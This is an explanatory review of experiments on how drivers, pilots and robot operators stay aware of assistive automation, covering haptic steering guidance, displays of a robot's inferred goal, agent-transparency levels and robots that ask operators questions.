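Another Delft simulator experiment tested more directly whether drivers come to depend on haptic guidance. Thirty-two people steered at a fixed 100 km/h, once without guidance and once with each of four versions. Two versions guided continuously, one at normal strength and one at double. The other two, called bandwidth guidance, acted only when the car was about to stray more than half a metre from the lane centre, and one of these then kept guiding the car until it was nearly centred.

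The participants knew that the guidance might shut down, but not when. It shut down 41 metres before a bend, about a second and a half before they reached it. The table gives the average of each driver's largest distance from the lane centre in that bend and in an identical one earlier in the drive.

| Steering | Earlier bend, guidance on | Later bend, guidance off |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance in either bend | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
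| Bandwidth | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Bandwidth, guiding back to the centre | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The more the guidance helped drivers, the worse they performed once it shut down. This resembles the lumberjack effect, even though these drivers had been steering the whole time. However, only the double-strength guidance led to significantly worse performance after the shutdown than unassisted steering.

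Researchers call these errors after-effects. Someone who has learned to move against a force expects it to be there, and briefly keeps compensating for it after it is gone. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) simulates this by assuming that the driver steers for one second as though the guidance were still on, then switches to manual steering. At 100 km/h, the car covers 28 metres in that second. Because the delay is an assumption, the simulation can illustrate how reliance leads to errors but can't establish how long real drivers take to adjust.

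Drivers in the Delft experiment usually said afterwards that they had noticed the continuous guidance shutting down. With bandwidth guidance, most did not notice, and could not have, because the basic version had been active less than 3% of the time. Continuous force therefore made people more aware of whether the system was working, as Abbink would expect, but they still strayed further from the lane centre than the drivers who had not noticed the shutdown.

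The after-effects were brief, and the experimenters argued that they were less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. They based this on how soon the car would cross the lane boundary if it stayed on its current course. After the strong guidance stopped, the shortest time was 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 seconds for unassisted driving. But the 3.7 seconds was the minimum over about 14 seconds of driving, while the 2.4 seconds was the minimum over six and a half minutes. In the same bend, the figure for unassisted drivers was 5.2 seconds. A fair comparison would also need to account for how often the guidance fails, which this experiment couldn't measure.

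Some drivers resisted the strong guidance, while others almost let go of the wheel. Letting go worked well because the strong guidance alone would have kept the car an average of 16 centimetres from the lane centre, compared with 23 for the average unassisted driver. When a machine can steer that well alone, shared control can turn into supervision without anyone intending it. A driver who lets go no longer feels the force that was supposed to keep them informed.

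The results of the 2008 and Delft experiments are compatible because the experiments compared haptic guidance with different alternatives. Drivers with haptic guidance coped with a failure better than drivers who had handed over the steering, but those with strong guidance coped worse than drivers who had never had help.

### How drivers adapt to the help

Drivers may also change their behaviour while the guidance is working. In three early simulator experiments with 11 people, haptic guidance improved path following by at least 30%, and in one comparison it reduced the visual demand of steering by 29%. That could free drivers to watch for hazards or encourage them to look at the road less. Looking less would have been a problem here, because the automation could not detect some of the obstacles.

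Melman and colleagues examined how guidance affects drivers' speed. Twenty-four people drove a car 1.8 metres wide along a lane only 2.2 metres wide, with cones on both sides. They averaged 105.7 km/h without guidance and 113.3 km/h with continuous guidance, and the share of time they spent above 125 km/h rose from 10% to 24%. With guidance, they still spent less time outside the lane (3.4%, compared with 7.2% without it), but they lost part of the safety benefit by driving faster.

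One remedy was to weaken the guidance above 125 km/h and remove it at 130. Average speed then fell to 106.4 km/h, and drivers stayed in the lane as well as they had with continuous guidance. Bandwidth guidance also caused no significant increase in speed. Melman and colleagues had explained each system and let the drivers practise with it, so unfamiliarity with the guidance probably doesn't explain the speeding. An earlier study by other researchers found no difference in speed, but it compared separate groups of drivers and may have missed a small effect.

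Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, had 18 people make double lane changes in a simulator, both attentive and distracted. According to the preprint, *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the steering guidance when its strength was fixed. Guidance that adjusted its strength to the activity of the driver's forearm muscles reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane compared with both fixed guidance and manual steering, whether or not the driver was distracted.

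### A safety limit that moves with the fault

Systems that adapt to the operator measure the operator while the machine is helping, so faulty help can change the measurement meant to limit it. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, analyse this problem for a controller that limits assistance according to the pilot's workload.

A simplified example shows how the limit can drift. Suppose a controller allows assistance as long as the pilot's workload stays within 2 points of its value a minute earlier. Workload starts at 10, and faulty assistance raises it by 1 point a minute. After ten minutes workload has doubled without ever exceeding the limit, because the limit has risen with it. If the controller had instead compared workload with that of an unassisted pilot, which would still be 10, it would have stopped the assistance as soon as workload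 passed 12.

A constant limit would not work in practice, because a pilot's workload also changes with the task. Uzun and Yildiz therefore run a simulated copy of the pilot and aircraft alongside the assisted flight. The copy follows the same target path without assistance, and the controller derives its workload limits from the copy. They define workload as

w = y² + (dy/dt)²

where y is the pilot's command. Workload is high when the pilot makes large or rapid control movements, so the formula measures control activity and not mental effort.

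At each moment, the controller applies the permitted assistance that is closest to what the assistance system requested. To be permitted, assistance has to keep workload between the two limits and keep the assisted flight close to the copy. Call the difference between the two e. It changes according to

de/dt = A · e + B · u_r

where A describes how the pilot and aircraft respond together, and B describes the effect of the machine's input u_r. Without assistance, u_r is zero and the last term disappears. Uzun and Yildiz assume that a well-trained pilot and the aircraft are stable together, so e then shrinks towards zero. Switching the assistance off is therefore always a permitted choice. They also calculate how much workload could differ between the assisted flight and the copy, and widen the limits to allow for it. From this they prove that a system that starts within all its limits stays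 within them.

The proof applies to a linear model in which a fixed formula describes the pilot, and the controller uses the same formula for its copy of the pilot. It also assumes the controller knows the path the pilot is trying to follow. Uzun and Yildiz then simulated an F-16 with a modelled pilot tracking a changing pitch angle, and introduced four faults. The table gives the change in tracking error relative to the pilot flying without assistance.

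| Assistance | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30% | −13% |
| Steadily growing bias | +14% | +1% |
| Frozen at one value | +8% | −1% |
| Reversed direction | +62% | +11% |
| Amplified 35 times | +77% | −13% |

While providing this protection, the controller also removed more than half of the benefit of assistance that was working normally. For the growing bias, Uzun and Yildiz compared the new controller with their earlier one, which calculated its limits from the assisted flight. Unlike the new limits, the earlier ones moved with the fault. They also mention MCAS as a motivation, but they describe it as having a fixed level of authority, so it isn't an example of a drifting limit.

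The simulations tested only the controller, with no human participants. Uzun and Yildiz suggest that assistance that lowers workload too far puts situation awareness at risk, and their controller has both a lower and an upper limit on workload. But a pilot can make large corrections without knowing what they are correcting for, so a minimum amount of control activity doesn't guarantee understanding. Real pilots may also change how they fly when the assistance behaves strangely, which the fixed formula doesn't allow for. In the Delft experiment, some drivers fought the strong guidance and others nearly let go of the wheel, so a single model of an average driver would have given the controller the wrong baseline for many of them.

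## Does showing the operator what a robot is trying to do help?

Lane-keeping guidance always has the same goal, so drivers know what it is trying to do even when they can't tell how hard it is steering. In shared autonomy, the robot's estimate of the user's goal can be wrong, so the user needs to know which object it is helping them reach. Researchers have tried to convey this through pictures, speech, touch and the robot's movement.

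### Why the arm's movement may not reveal its goal

Suppose a cup and a plate stand close together on a table and a user pushes the joystick towards them. A typical system gives each object a probability of being the one the user wants, then updates it after every input according to how likely a person who wanted that object would be to make that input. If a person who wanted the cup would make the input with a probability of 0.6, and a person who wanted the plate would make it with a probability of 0.5, the system multiplies the odds that the user wants the cup by 1.2. Starting from 50%, the probability that the user wants the cup rises to 55% after one such input and 86% after ten.

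By then the robot may be strongly assisting movement towards the cup, but the arm would move in almost the same direction if it were heading for the plate. The 86% may also be too high. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, treat each input as separate evidence about the goal, as is common, but ten readings from a single push are nearly the same evidence counted ten times.

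In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could tell a robot's goal from its motion alone. Twenty participants steered a dot across a screen towards one of two targets, which were only about 2 degrees apart from the starting point. The program paused halfway through the movement and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants answered correctly in 54% of trials, barely better than chance.

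The researchers also tried "legible" motion, which exaggerates the difference between goals. The robot favoured movements that a user would be much more likely to make towards the inferred target than towards the other one, even if they lengthened the path. Participants then named the inferred target correctly in 96% to 99% of trials. Some of that improvement may come from how they answered, because participants who assumed that the robot was right would answer correctly whenever the robot had inferred the right target.

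In a second experiment, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick input by 27% but made the task take 12% longer.

When a robot helps the user towards the wrong object, the error can also look like a fault in the controls. Suppose the user wants a cup on the left, but the robot infers that they want a plate on the right. The user pushes left at 10 cm/s, and the robot commands 10 cm/s to the right. If the software blends the two inputs equally, the arm stops. If the robot's input has a weight of one quarter, the arm moves left at 5 cm/s. The user sees a stuck or sluggish arm and might reasonably blame the joystick, the motors or a signal delay.

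*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes a related problem, in which the assistance kept moving the arm back to a wrong position while the user tried to adjust it. To someone who didn't know the assistance was doing this, the arm would seem much like one with a drifting joystick.

The user's diagnosis changes what they do next. A person who suspects a weak motor may push harder in the same direction, while one who knows that the robot has picked the plate can make an unmistakable movement towards the cup. Correct help can also be confusing. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) points out that an arm may have to move away from the right object briefly to get around a joint limit. These examples follow from how the systems work, but the experiments don't show how often users mistake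 wrong help for a fault.

### One algorithm with six interfaces

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) kept the assistance algorithm the same and changed only what users saw or heard, so a change in the algorithm couldn't explain any difference in the results. Their 25 participants, recruited on a university campus, moved a robot arm with a game controller. The algorithm inferred which object they wanted from their joystick inputs and the view from a camera on the arm.

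Each person did two tasks. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, they picked a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can out of six objects on a cluttered table, and put them in the right recycling bins in a fixed order. They did each task under six conditions, in random order, and then chose the condition they preferred.

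| Condition | Information about the inferred goal | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | None | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance only | None | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the inferred object | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes around all candidate objects, with names, confidence scores and colours from red to green | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse spoken | The object's name, whenever the inference changed | 12% | 16% |
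| Rich spoken | The name and confidence score of every object above 40% | 0% | 8% |

The pictures appeared on a tablet and the speech came through headphones. Once the arm grasped an object, the displays switched to the places where the user might want to put it.

Belsare and colleagues measured goal agreement as the share of time the robot's inferred goal matched the task's goal. They also counted how often the inferred goal changed during a trial, and called these changes corrective inputs. They reasoned that because the algorithm and the surroundings stayed the same, differences in the number of changes had to come from how people moved the joystick. In both tasks, all four displays increased agreement and reduced changes compared with assistance alone. There were no significant differences between the displays on either measure.

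The researchers report F statistics, which can be converted into an effect size called partial eta squared:

η² = (F · df₁) / (F · df₁ + df₂)

Here df₁ and df₂ are the degrees of freedom, 4 and 96. For goal agreement in the sorting task, F was 20.89, so η² is 83.56 / 179.56, or about 0.47. Differences between conditions therefore accounted for about 47% of the variation left after removing steady differences between participants.

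| Outcome | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal agreement | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Changes in the inferred goal | 0.44 | 0.28 |

These are large effects. But each figure covers all five assisted conditions together, so it doesn't say how much agreement any one display added.

The results for trust were weaker. On a seven-point scale, the sparse visual display raised average trust in the sorting task from 4.56 to 5.52, the only significant increase over assistance alone. In the shelving task, the same display raised it from 4.40 to 5.28, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect on trust depends on the task, but increases of 0.96 and 0.88 points are too similar to be strong evidence for this. Participants also knew which condition they were using, which may have influenced their ratings.

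Preferences changed more clearly. Thirteen of the 25 participants chose the rich visual display for shelving, but only four chose it for sorting, where 12 preferred the sparse one. The researchers attribute the change to clutter, because more objects meant more boxes, names and numbers to read. One participant had liked the confidence scores while shelving but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

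Clutter is a plausible explanation, although the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the fixed order in sorting. People's preferences reversed, but they did about equally well with both visual displays. The rich spoken display was unpopular in both tasks. A voice is harder to ignore than a number on a tablet, especially when the inferred goal keeps changing.

### Agreement is not the same as awareness

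Goal agreement measures how well the robot has inferred the user's goal. Situation awareness would include how well the user knows the robot's goal. The two are connected because a user who sees a box around the wrong object can steer more clearly towards the right one, which gives the algorithm better evidence of the user's goal. But a user could also move the joystick around until the box landed on the right object, without understanding why the robot had been wrong or knowing what path the arm would take next.

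Changes in the inferred goal are an imperfect measure of corrections too. If the robot picks a mustard bottle as the goal at the start and never changes its inference, the count is zero, even if the user is struggling towards a sports drink the whole time. A mistake that the user notices and fixes at once raises the count to one. Uncorrected errors probably don't explain the results, since agreement rose as the number of changes fell. Still, the researchers didn't stop the arm to ask participants what it was about to do, or make the assistance fail so they could see how people recovered.

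### Showing the path or feeling the command

Brooks and Szafir had already tested whether users need to see more than the goal. Their 27 participants used a robot arm to grasp four objects on a table while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view. One group saw no graphics about the assistance. Another saw a sphere around an object once the algorithm's estimate of the probability that it was the user's goal rose above 50%. A third group also saw ghostly images of the robot's gripper at points along its planned path. Everyone used three versions of the assistance, in which the robot's input had a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.99.

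| Display | Share of movement without user input | Predictability, out of 5 | Usability, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.22 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.26 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.15 | 77 |

When people could see both the robot's goal and its path, they left the joystick alone for significantly more time and found the robot significantly more predictable. Showing only the goal had neither effect. The differences in usability were not significant.

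In Belsare's experiment, by contrast, a box around the goal was enough to improve agreement. The two results are compatible, because people may need different information for different decisions. Users who know the robot's goal can decide whether to correct it, but before letting go of the joystick, they may also want to know that the arm won't knock something over on the way. The 2020 study was also less likely to detect a small benefit from the sphere, because it compared separate groups of people, while Belsare and colleagues compared each person with themselves.

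Letting go of the controls is not always a good sign. It makes sense if the user has checked the path and keeps watching the arm, but some of the Delft drivers almost let go of the wheel and then had to cope when the guidance stopped. Brooks and Szafir counted time without input only in successful grasps, so their measure can't show whether people would have noticed a bad plan in time.

A person can also feel what a machine is doing without seeing its plan. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie tested this in *Embodied Supervision* (2024) with ten people acting as supervisors. An experimenter stood in for the automation, using a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets, and switched between them. The supervisor saw the cursor and all three targets, and pressed a key to show which one the experimenter was following.

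The joystick set the cursor's speed, so its position gave an early clue to where the cursor was going. In a simple model, the distance from the cursor to the target is roughly

u / K

where u is the commanded speed and K describes how strongly the operator responds to an error. If K is 4.3 per second and the joystick commands 8.6 cm/s to the right, the target is about 2 cm to the right of the cursor. In a simulation, adding this estimate to the cursor's position reduced the error in locating the target by about 30%, compared with using the cursor's position alone.

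The supervisor had a joystick too. In one condition, a bar made it move with the experimenter's joystick, and the supervisor rested a hand on it without trying to steer. In another, the supervisor only watched it move, and in the third it stayed still.

| Supervisor's joystick | Time with the correct target selected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Moving, watched | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
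| Moving, felt | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

For accuracy, only the difference between feeling and watching the joystick was significant. Participants answered correctly for about a second and a half longer in a 90-second trial when they felt the command than when they had no access to it, but that difference could be chance. Participants had practised supervising with a hand on the moving joystick but not while watching it. When they could only watch, some found the joystick distracting and others ignored it.

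This test comes closer to measuring awareness than agreement or hands-off time does, because it checked whether people could correctly say what the "automation" was pursuing. It gives modest support to the NTSB's view that a pilot holding the wheel knows more than one watching it. However, Gilbert and colleagues had a person play the automation, and the supervisors knew they had one simple question to answer, whereas a pilot dealing with a failed engine has no such prompt to think about the wheel.

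### Operators who are looking elsewhere

Operators can't learn what a robot is trying to do from a display they aren't looking at. Mullen and colleagues had ten people guide a robot arm while playing a game on a screen they couldn't watch at the same time as the arm. A headset showed the robot's likely goals as coloured paths, and a wristband squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance. The headset alone did not significantly reduce the time people spent guiding the robot, compared with a computer display that also gave text alerts. The wristband helped people score higher in the game, and using both devices reduced guiding time the most.

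In one of the four tasks, the robot lost track of the user's goal halfway through, so the user had to teach it again. This comes close to testing recovery, but the published results combine all four tasks, so they don't show how well people handled it.

In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), operators missed messages during a more demanding job. Three groups of ten people controlled a pair of robot arms through a camera view to move blocks and test tubes. One group worked without assistance. In the other two, the robot sometimes took over one arm, and the handle in the operator's hand moved with it. A pop-up message announced the assistance, but operators concentrating on the camera view overlooked it, which led to minor conflicts over control.

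In the first task, the two assisted groups also reported more mental workload, averaging 5.9 and 6.2 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for the group without assistance. Liang and colleagues attribute this to learning to work with a robot that intervenes. The comparison is only descriptive, and with ten people in each group, the difference could reflect who happened to be in them. Still, the missed messages and conflicts show that operators may not notice information on a screen, even when a moving handle gives them another clue.

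### Testing awareness and errors more directly

In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) used SAGAT, the method of stopping a task and asking questions. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room set up like a search-and-rescue site. The robot explored the room and marked tables where the participant had to solve a puzzle. Participants couldn't see one half of the room from the other, so they relied partly on a display of the robot's position and planned path. One group saw the display in an augmented-reality headset, and the other saw equivalent information on a phone.

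The headset group was better at perceiving basic facts about the robot, but no better at understanding what it was doing or predicting what it would do next. They were also no more aware of their surroundings, which included a remote-controlled car and a person walking past. A possible reason, based on eye tracking, is that the headset freed people from looking at a map, but they turned that attention to the graphics instead of the room.

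Both groups had the information, so this experiment can't show how much it helped compared with having none. But its results suggest that Belsare's participants might have known which object the robot had inferred without being any better at predicting a collision.

*Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest evidence on how people cope with a robot's mistake. Sixteen people handed a cube to a robot arm, with and without headset graphics showing where the robot estimated the cube to be and how it planned to grasp it. In half the conditions, the researchers added an error of about 10 cm to the robot's estimate, so the person had to move the cube into the gripper.

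Each condition continued until the group had completed 48 successful handovers. When the robot's estimate was accurate, four handovers failed with the graphics and four without. When the estimate was wrong, four failed with the graphics and ten without. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a display can help people work around an error by showing them where the robot will reach.

This error was easy to recognise because the person was holding the real cube and could see that the outline was in the wrong place. The robot also slowed down for the last 7 cm, which left time to respond. It is harder for a user when a robot arm confidently helps towards the wrong object, because the user has to both notice the mistake and overcome the assistance. Liu and colleagues did not test this case, but warn that strong, legible assistance could make a wrong inference harder for the user to ignore.

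## How much should the machine report, and when?

The displays in those experiments mostly showed which object a robot had picked, and a few added its path. A machine can also report why it chose a plan, how the plan is likely to turn out and what could go wrong. Each addition takes time to read, though, and operators usually have other work to do.

### The transparency model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which sorts what a machine could report into three levels. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goal and plan. Level 2 covers the reasons for the plan, including constraints and trade-offs. Level 3 covers the expected outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast.

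Suppose a hospital robot is carrying blood samples to the laboratory, and a porter looks after several such robots while doing other work. The robot could send one message at each level.

| Level | Message |
|---|---|
| 1. Current action and plan | "Taking samples to the laboratory. Switching from the west corridor to the east corridor." |
| 2. Reasons | "Beds are blocking the west corridor, and the samples must arrive within 20 minutes." |
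| 3. Expected outcome and uncertainty | "Expected arrival in 12 minutes. The east lift may be out of service, which would add 10 minutes." |

The porter knows from the first message that the robot isn't lost when it turns east. The porter can check the second message and, if the beds have just gone, send the robot back to the west corridor. The third shows that the samples could take 22 minutes and miss their deadline, so the porter might decide to carry them by hand.

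The levels correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but Chen and colleagues thought that an operator short of time might need only the planned action and the expected result, not the reasons. Their model doesn't specify how much of each type of information a designer should show, or when. Level 3 also combines the forecast of 12 minutes with the warning about the lift, though people may respond differently to forecasts and to uncertainty.

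### Five studies of transparency

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. In each study, researchers varied how much a simulated agent explained to the people working with it. People generally performed better when they could see the agent's reasons, but further information did not reliably improve their performance.

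A study by Mercado and colleagues found the clearest improvement. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles and had to accept or reject the agent's preferred plan. The percentages for the plan alone are calculated from the differences Bhaskara gives.

| Information shown | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

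Giving reasons helped with both kinds of decision. Adding notes about uncertainty made almost no difference when the advice was good, but it helped people catch bad advice. A typical note identified a specific weakness in the plan, such as the agent not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

In a route-planning experiment by Wright and others, participants used less fuel when they could see the machine's reasons, but adding predictions reduced the saving. Battery use did not differ significantly between the conditions.

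Three of the five studies measured workload with a questionnaire, and none found a significant effect of transparency. Two of the three that measured response time found no effect either. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that reading explanations takes no effort, because a questionnaire at the end of a task can miss small or brief increases in workload.

The findings on trust were inconsistent. Mercado's participants trusted the agent's decisions more when they saw reasons and uncertainty than when they saw only the plan. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust was higher when the display showed predicted outcomes, but when it also showed uncertainty, trust no longer differed significantly from that in any other condition. The studies are hard to combine because, after the reasons, some added forecasts, others added uncertainty, and one added the age of the agent's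 information.

Bhaskara found awareness scores only in the study by Selkowitz and colleagues, who used SAGAT to question people monitoring a robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. Adding forecasts to the robot's reasons improved comprehension and projection but not perception. When uncertainty was added as well, the scores did not differ significantly from those in any other condition, so the benefit was no longer clear. This does not show that adding uncertainty lowered the scores, although Bhaskara treats it as evidence that too much information can do harm.

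### RoboLeader

Another of the five studies was the first of two experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that plans convoy routes. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes both experiments in full and reports awareness scores that the Australian review lacks.

Sixty people recruited through a Florida university each guided one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles through a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the route, such as fog or heavy traffic. A commander sent messages about whether a hazard was real or had cleared. As the convoy approached a hazard, RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant could accept or reject. Four of its six recommendations in each half-hour mission were correct. To recognise the two incorrect ones, participants had to keep up with the commander's messages while searching camera views for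 threats.

The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and the third saw the reason and how many hours ago the report had arrived. Each participant received 18 recommendations over three missions and should have rejected six of them. The awareness scores in the table could be negative.

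| Average result | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Perception | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Comprehension | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| Projection | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |

People accepted more than half of the bad recommendations when RoboLeader gave no reason, but fewer than a fifth when it gave one, significantly fewer than in either of the other groups. All three groups rejected good recommendations at about the same low rate, so the people given a reason were not simply rejecting more advice overall. The reason probably helped by showing participants what to check. Someone who saw that the recommendation was meant to avoid fog could recall whether the commander had reported that the fog had cleared.

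Adding the age of the report undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous. When a report of fog is six hours old, people wonder whether the fog is still there, but they can't tell from the report's age. The researchers had also expected information overload, but the third group reported no more workload overall than the second and, if anything, felt less hurried and less frustrated.

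The third group accepted more bad advice than the second but scored significantly higher on perception. The perception questions were about people and objects around the convoy, so participants could answer them well and still misjudge a recommendation. Projection scores tended to rise with each addition to the message, while comprehension scores did not differ significantly. The second group, which judged the recommendations best, also trusted RoboLeader least, which was reasonable because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time.

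Wright and colleagues treat accepting a bad recommendation as complacency, although some of these errors may have been misreadings of the commander's messages. They expected quick decisions to help tell the two apart, but decision time was not much help. Overall decision times hardly differed between groups, and the group that made the fewest errors was also the quickest when it did make one, taking about 6 seconds compared with about 8 in the other groups.

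In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the recommended detour as well as on the original route. Here, seeing RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency. Ambiguous information still appeared to encourage it, and participants who received it performed worse and decided faster. Wright and colleagues measured spatial ability, control of attention, working memory and attitudes to automation. These individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment, and affected awareness and trust as well as decisions.

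A likely explanation is that participants could now compare the two routes themselves, so the reason gave them less new information. Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation. This suggestion depends on comparing two separate experiments, but it gives designers good reason to ask whether any explanation helps the operator check the advice.

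### The Army study of displays and handoffs

RoboLeader's simulation paused while participants decided, which a real aircraft would not do. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave 24 US Army aviators less time to think. The aviators had to put out warning lights, retune radios, keep a drifting circle on target and balance the fuel in two tanks, all at once on one computer screen. Automation could take over any of these tasks, but it performed them only about as well as a novice or slightly better.

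A program estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks in progress. If the estimate rose above an upper limit, the program selected a task to automate, and if the estimate fell below a lower limit, the program selected one to give back. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour and the aviator decided what to do. With forced handoffs, the program made the change itself and the aviator could not overrule it. The transparent display had a panel showing the workload estimate and the limits, while the opaque display showed only the switches. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each combination of handoff and display.

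Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and worsened awareness, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. However, their reported averages contradict part of this conclusion. The awareness scores below come from SAGAT and range from 0 to 1.

| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
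|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Comprehension was better with the opaque display. Projection was much better with the transparent one, although Vogl and colleagues repeatedly claim the opposite. They also report that transparency harmed multitasking and responses to the warning lights. But they had reversed the signs of those scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and with the original signs restored, both scores are better with the transparent display. Either the table or their interpretation has the direction wrong, so the study gives little support for hiding the automation's state from pilots.

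The significant effect of transparency on workload came from a test that combined ten measures. When Vogl and colleagues tested the measures separately, only multitasking and the warning lights showed an effect. Self-rated workload, heart activity and pupil size did not differ significantly between displays or between types of handoff. Neither did self-rated awareness or answers to the trust questionnaire. Transparency had no significant effect on the combined measure of trust, and the type of handoff had none on the combined measure of workload.

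The evidence for voluntary handoffs is more consistent. They improved comprehension and performance on the radio task, although perception was significantly lower than with forced handoffs. One comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated, and people are likely to remember a switch they pressed themselves. A forced handoff, by contrast, resembles the uncommanded mode changes that surprised the 737 pilots.

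With voluntary handoffs, the aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but it could also be complacency, because the automation was far from perfect and someone still had to notice when it performed badly. The projection scores also need some caution, because one question asked how many seconds remained before the next workload rating. That tests awareness of the experiment's timing more than the ability to predict the automation.

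### Asking questions to keep people informed

A robot can also hold an operator's attention by asking for a decision. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, call one version of this "performative autonomy". The robot acts less autonomous than it is and asks for advice it doesn't appear to need, so that the person keeps thinking about what is happening.

They tested it online with 263 people, who watched a simulated robot move cargo around the International Space Station for eight minutes. Participants also did a memory task of varying difficulty, in which they typed numbers that had appeared earlier in a sequence. Every 80 seconds, the robot found something blocking the place where its cargo should go. It either chose another place silently, proposed one and asked for a yes or no, or asked the participant to choose.

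The researchers occasionally covered the screen and asked which of three places was blocked. Participants were right 44% of the time when the robot acted silently, 60% with yes-or-no questions and 62% with open choices. The questions did not increase self-rated workload, even when the memory task was hard.

The robot in this experiment always identified the best action. The benefits were less consistent in a second experiment with 318 people, in which the robot sometimes misidentified the blocked place and was wrong about where to put the cargo at least three times out of five.

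| Robot's behaviour | Awareness, easy memory task | Awareness, hard memory task |
|---|---|---|
| Acts silently | 59% | 38% |
| Asks yes or no | 34% | 38% |
| Offers a choice | 53% | 57% |

Open choices helped when the memory task was hard but had no clear benefit when it was easy. During the easy task, yes-or-no questions left people much less aware than silence did. Participants took an average of 15.9 seconds to answer yes-or-no questions and 8.7 seconds to make an open choice. With a yes-or-no question every 80 seconds, the robot would spend about a fifth of its time waiting for answers. Yes-or-no answers led to the best action in 54% of cases, compared with 78% for open choices.

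Roy and colleagues suggest that checking a proposal takes longer because people have to work out the right answer and then compare it with the robot's. If they reject the proposal, they also have to answer a second question. They might also spend time considering whether the robot made a mistake. Awareness may also have been low because a proposal based on a false reading could lead people to remember the wrong place as blocked.

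Questions also give people a chance to overrule a robot that is right. If people choose correctly 78% of the time, a robot that is right more often would get better results by acting alone. A designer who has that robot ask anyway would be accepting some worse decisions in exchange for an operator who is readier to step in when the robot fails. Roy and colleagues did not measure decision quality in the first experiment, where any disagreement with the robot would have been a mistake.

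The experiment also did not test whether the robot's questions worked better than plain statements would have. The questions drew attention to the blocked place, which was the subject of the awareness test, so a statement might have worked as well. The experiment lasted only eight minutes, so it cannot show whether people would keep answering carefully after months of questions. People could also become less careful when AI agents repeatedly ask them for approval.

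### Continuous displays, alerts and messages about changes of plan

A machine can show its state all the time, alert the operator when something crosses a threshold, or send a message when its plan changes. In the Army study, a panel showed workload continuously, and suggested handoffs appeared when a threshold was crossed. RoboLeader sent a message whenever it recommended a new route. None of these experiments varied the timing while keeping the information the same, and Roy and colleagues list the frequency of questions as something still to test. For now, a comparison has to rely on how each schedule works and on what happened in the earlier cases.

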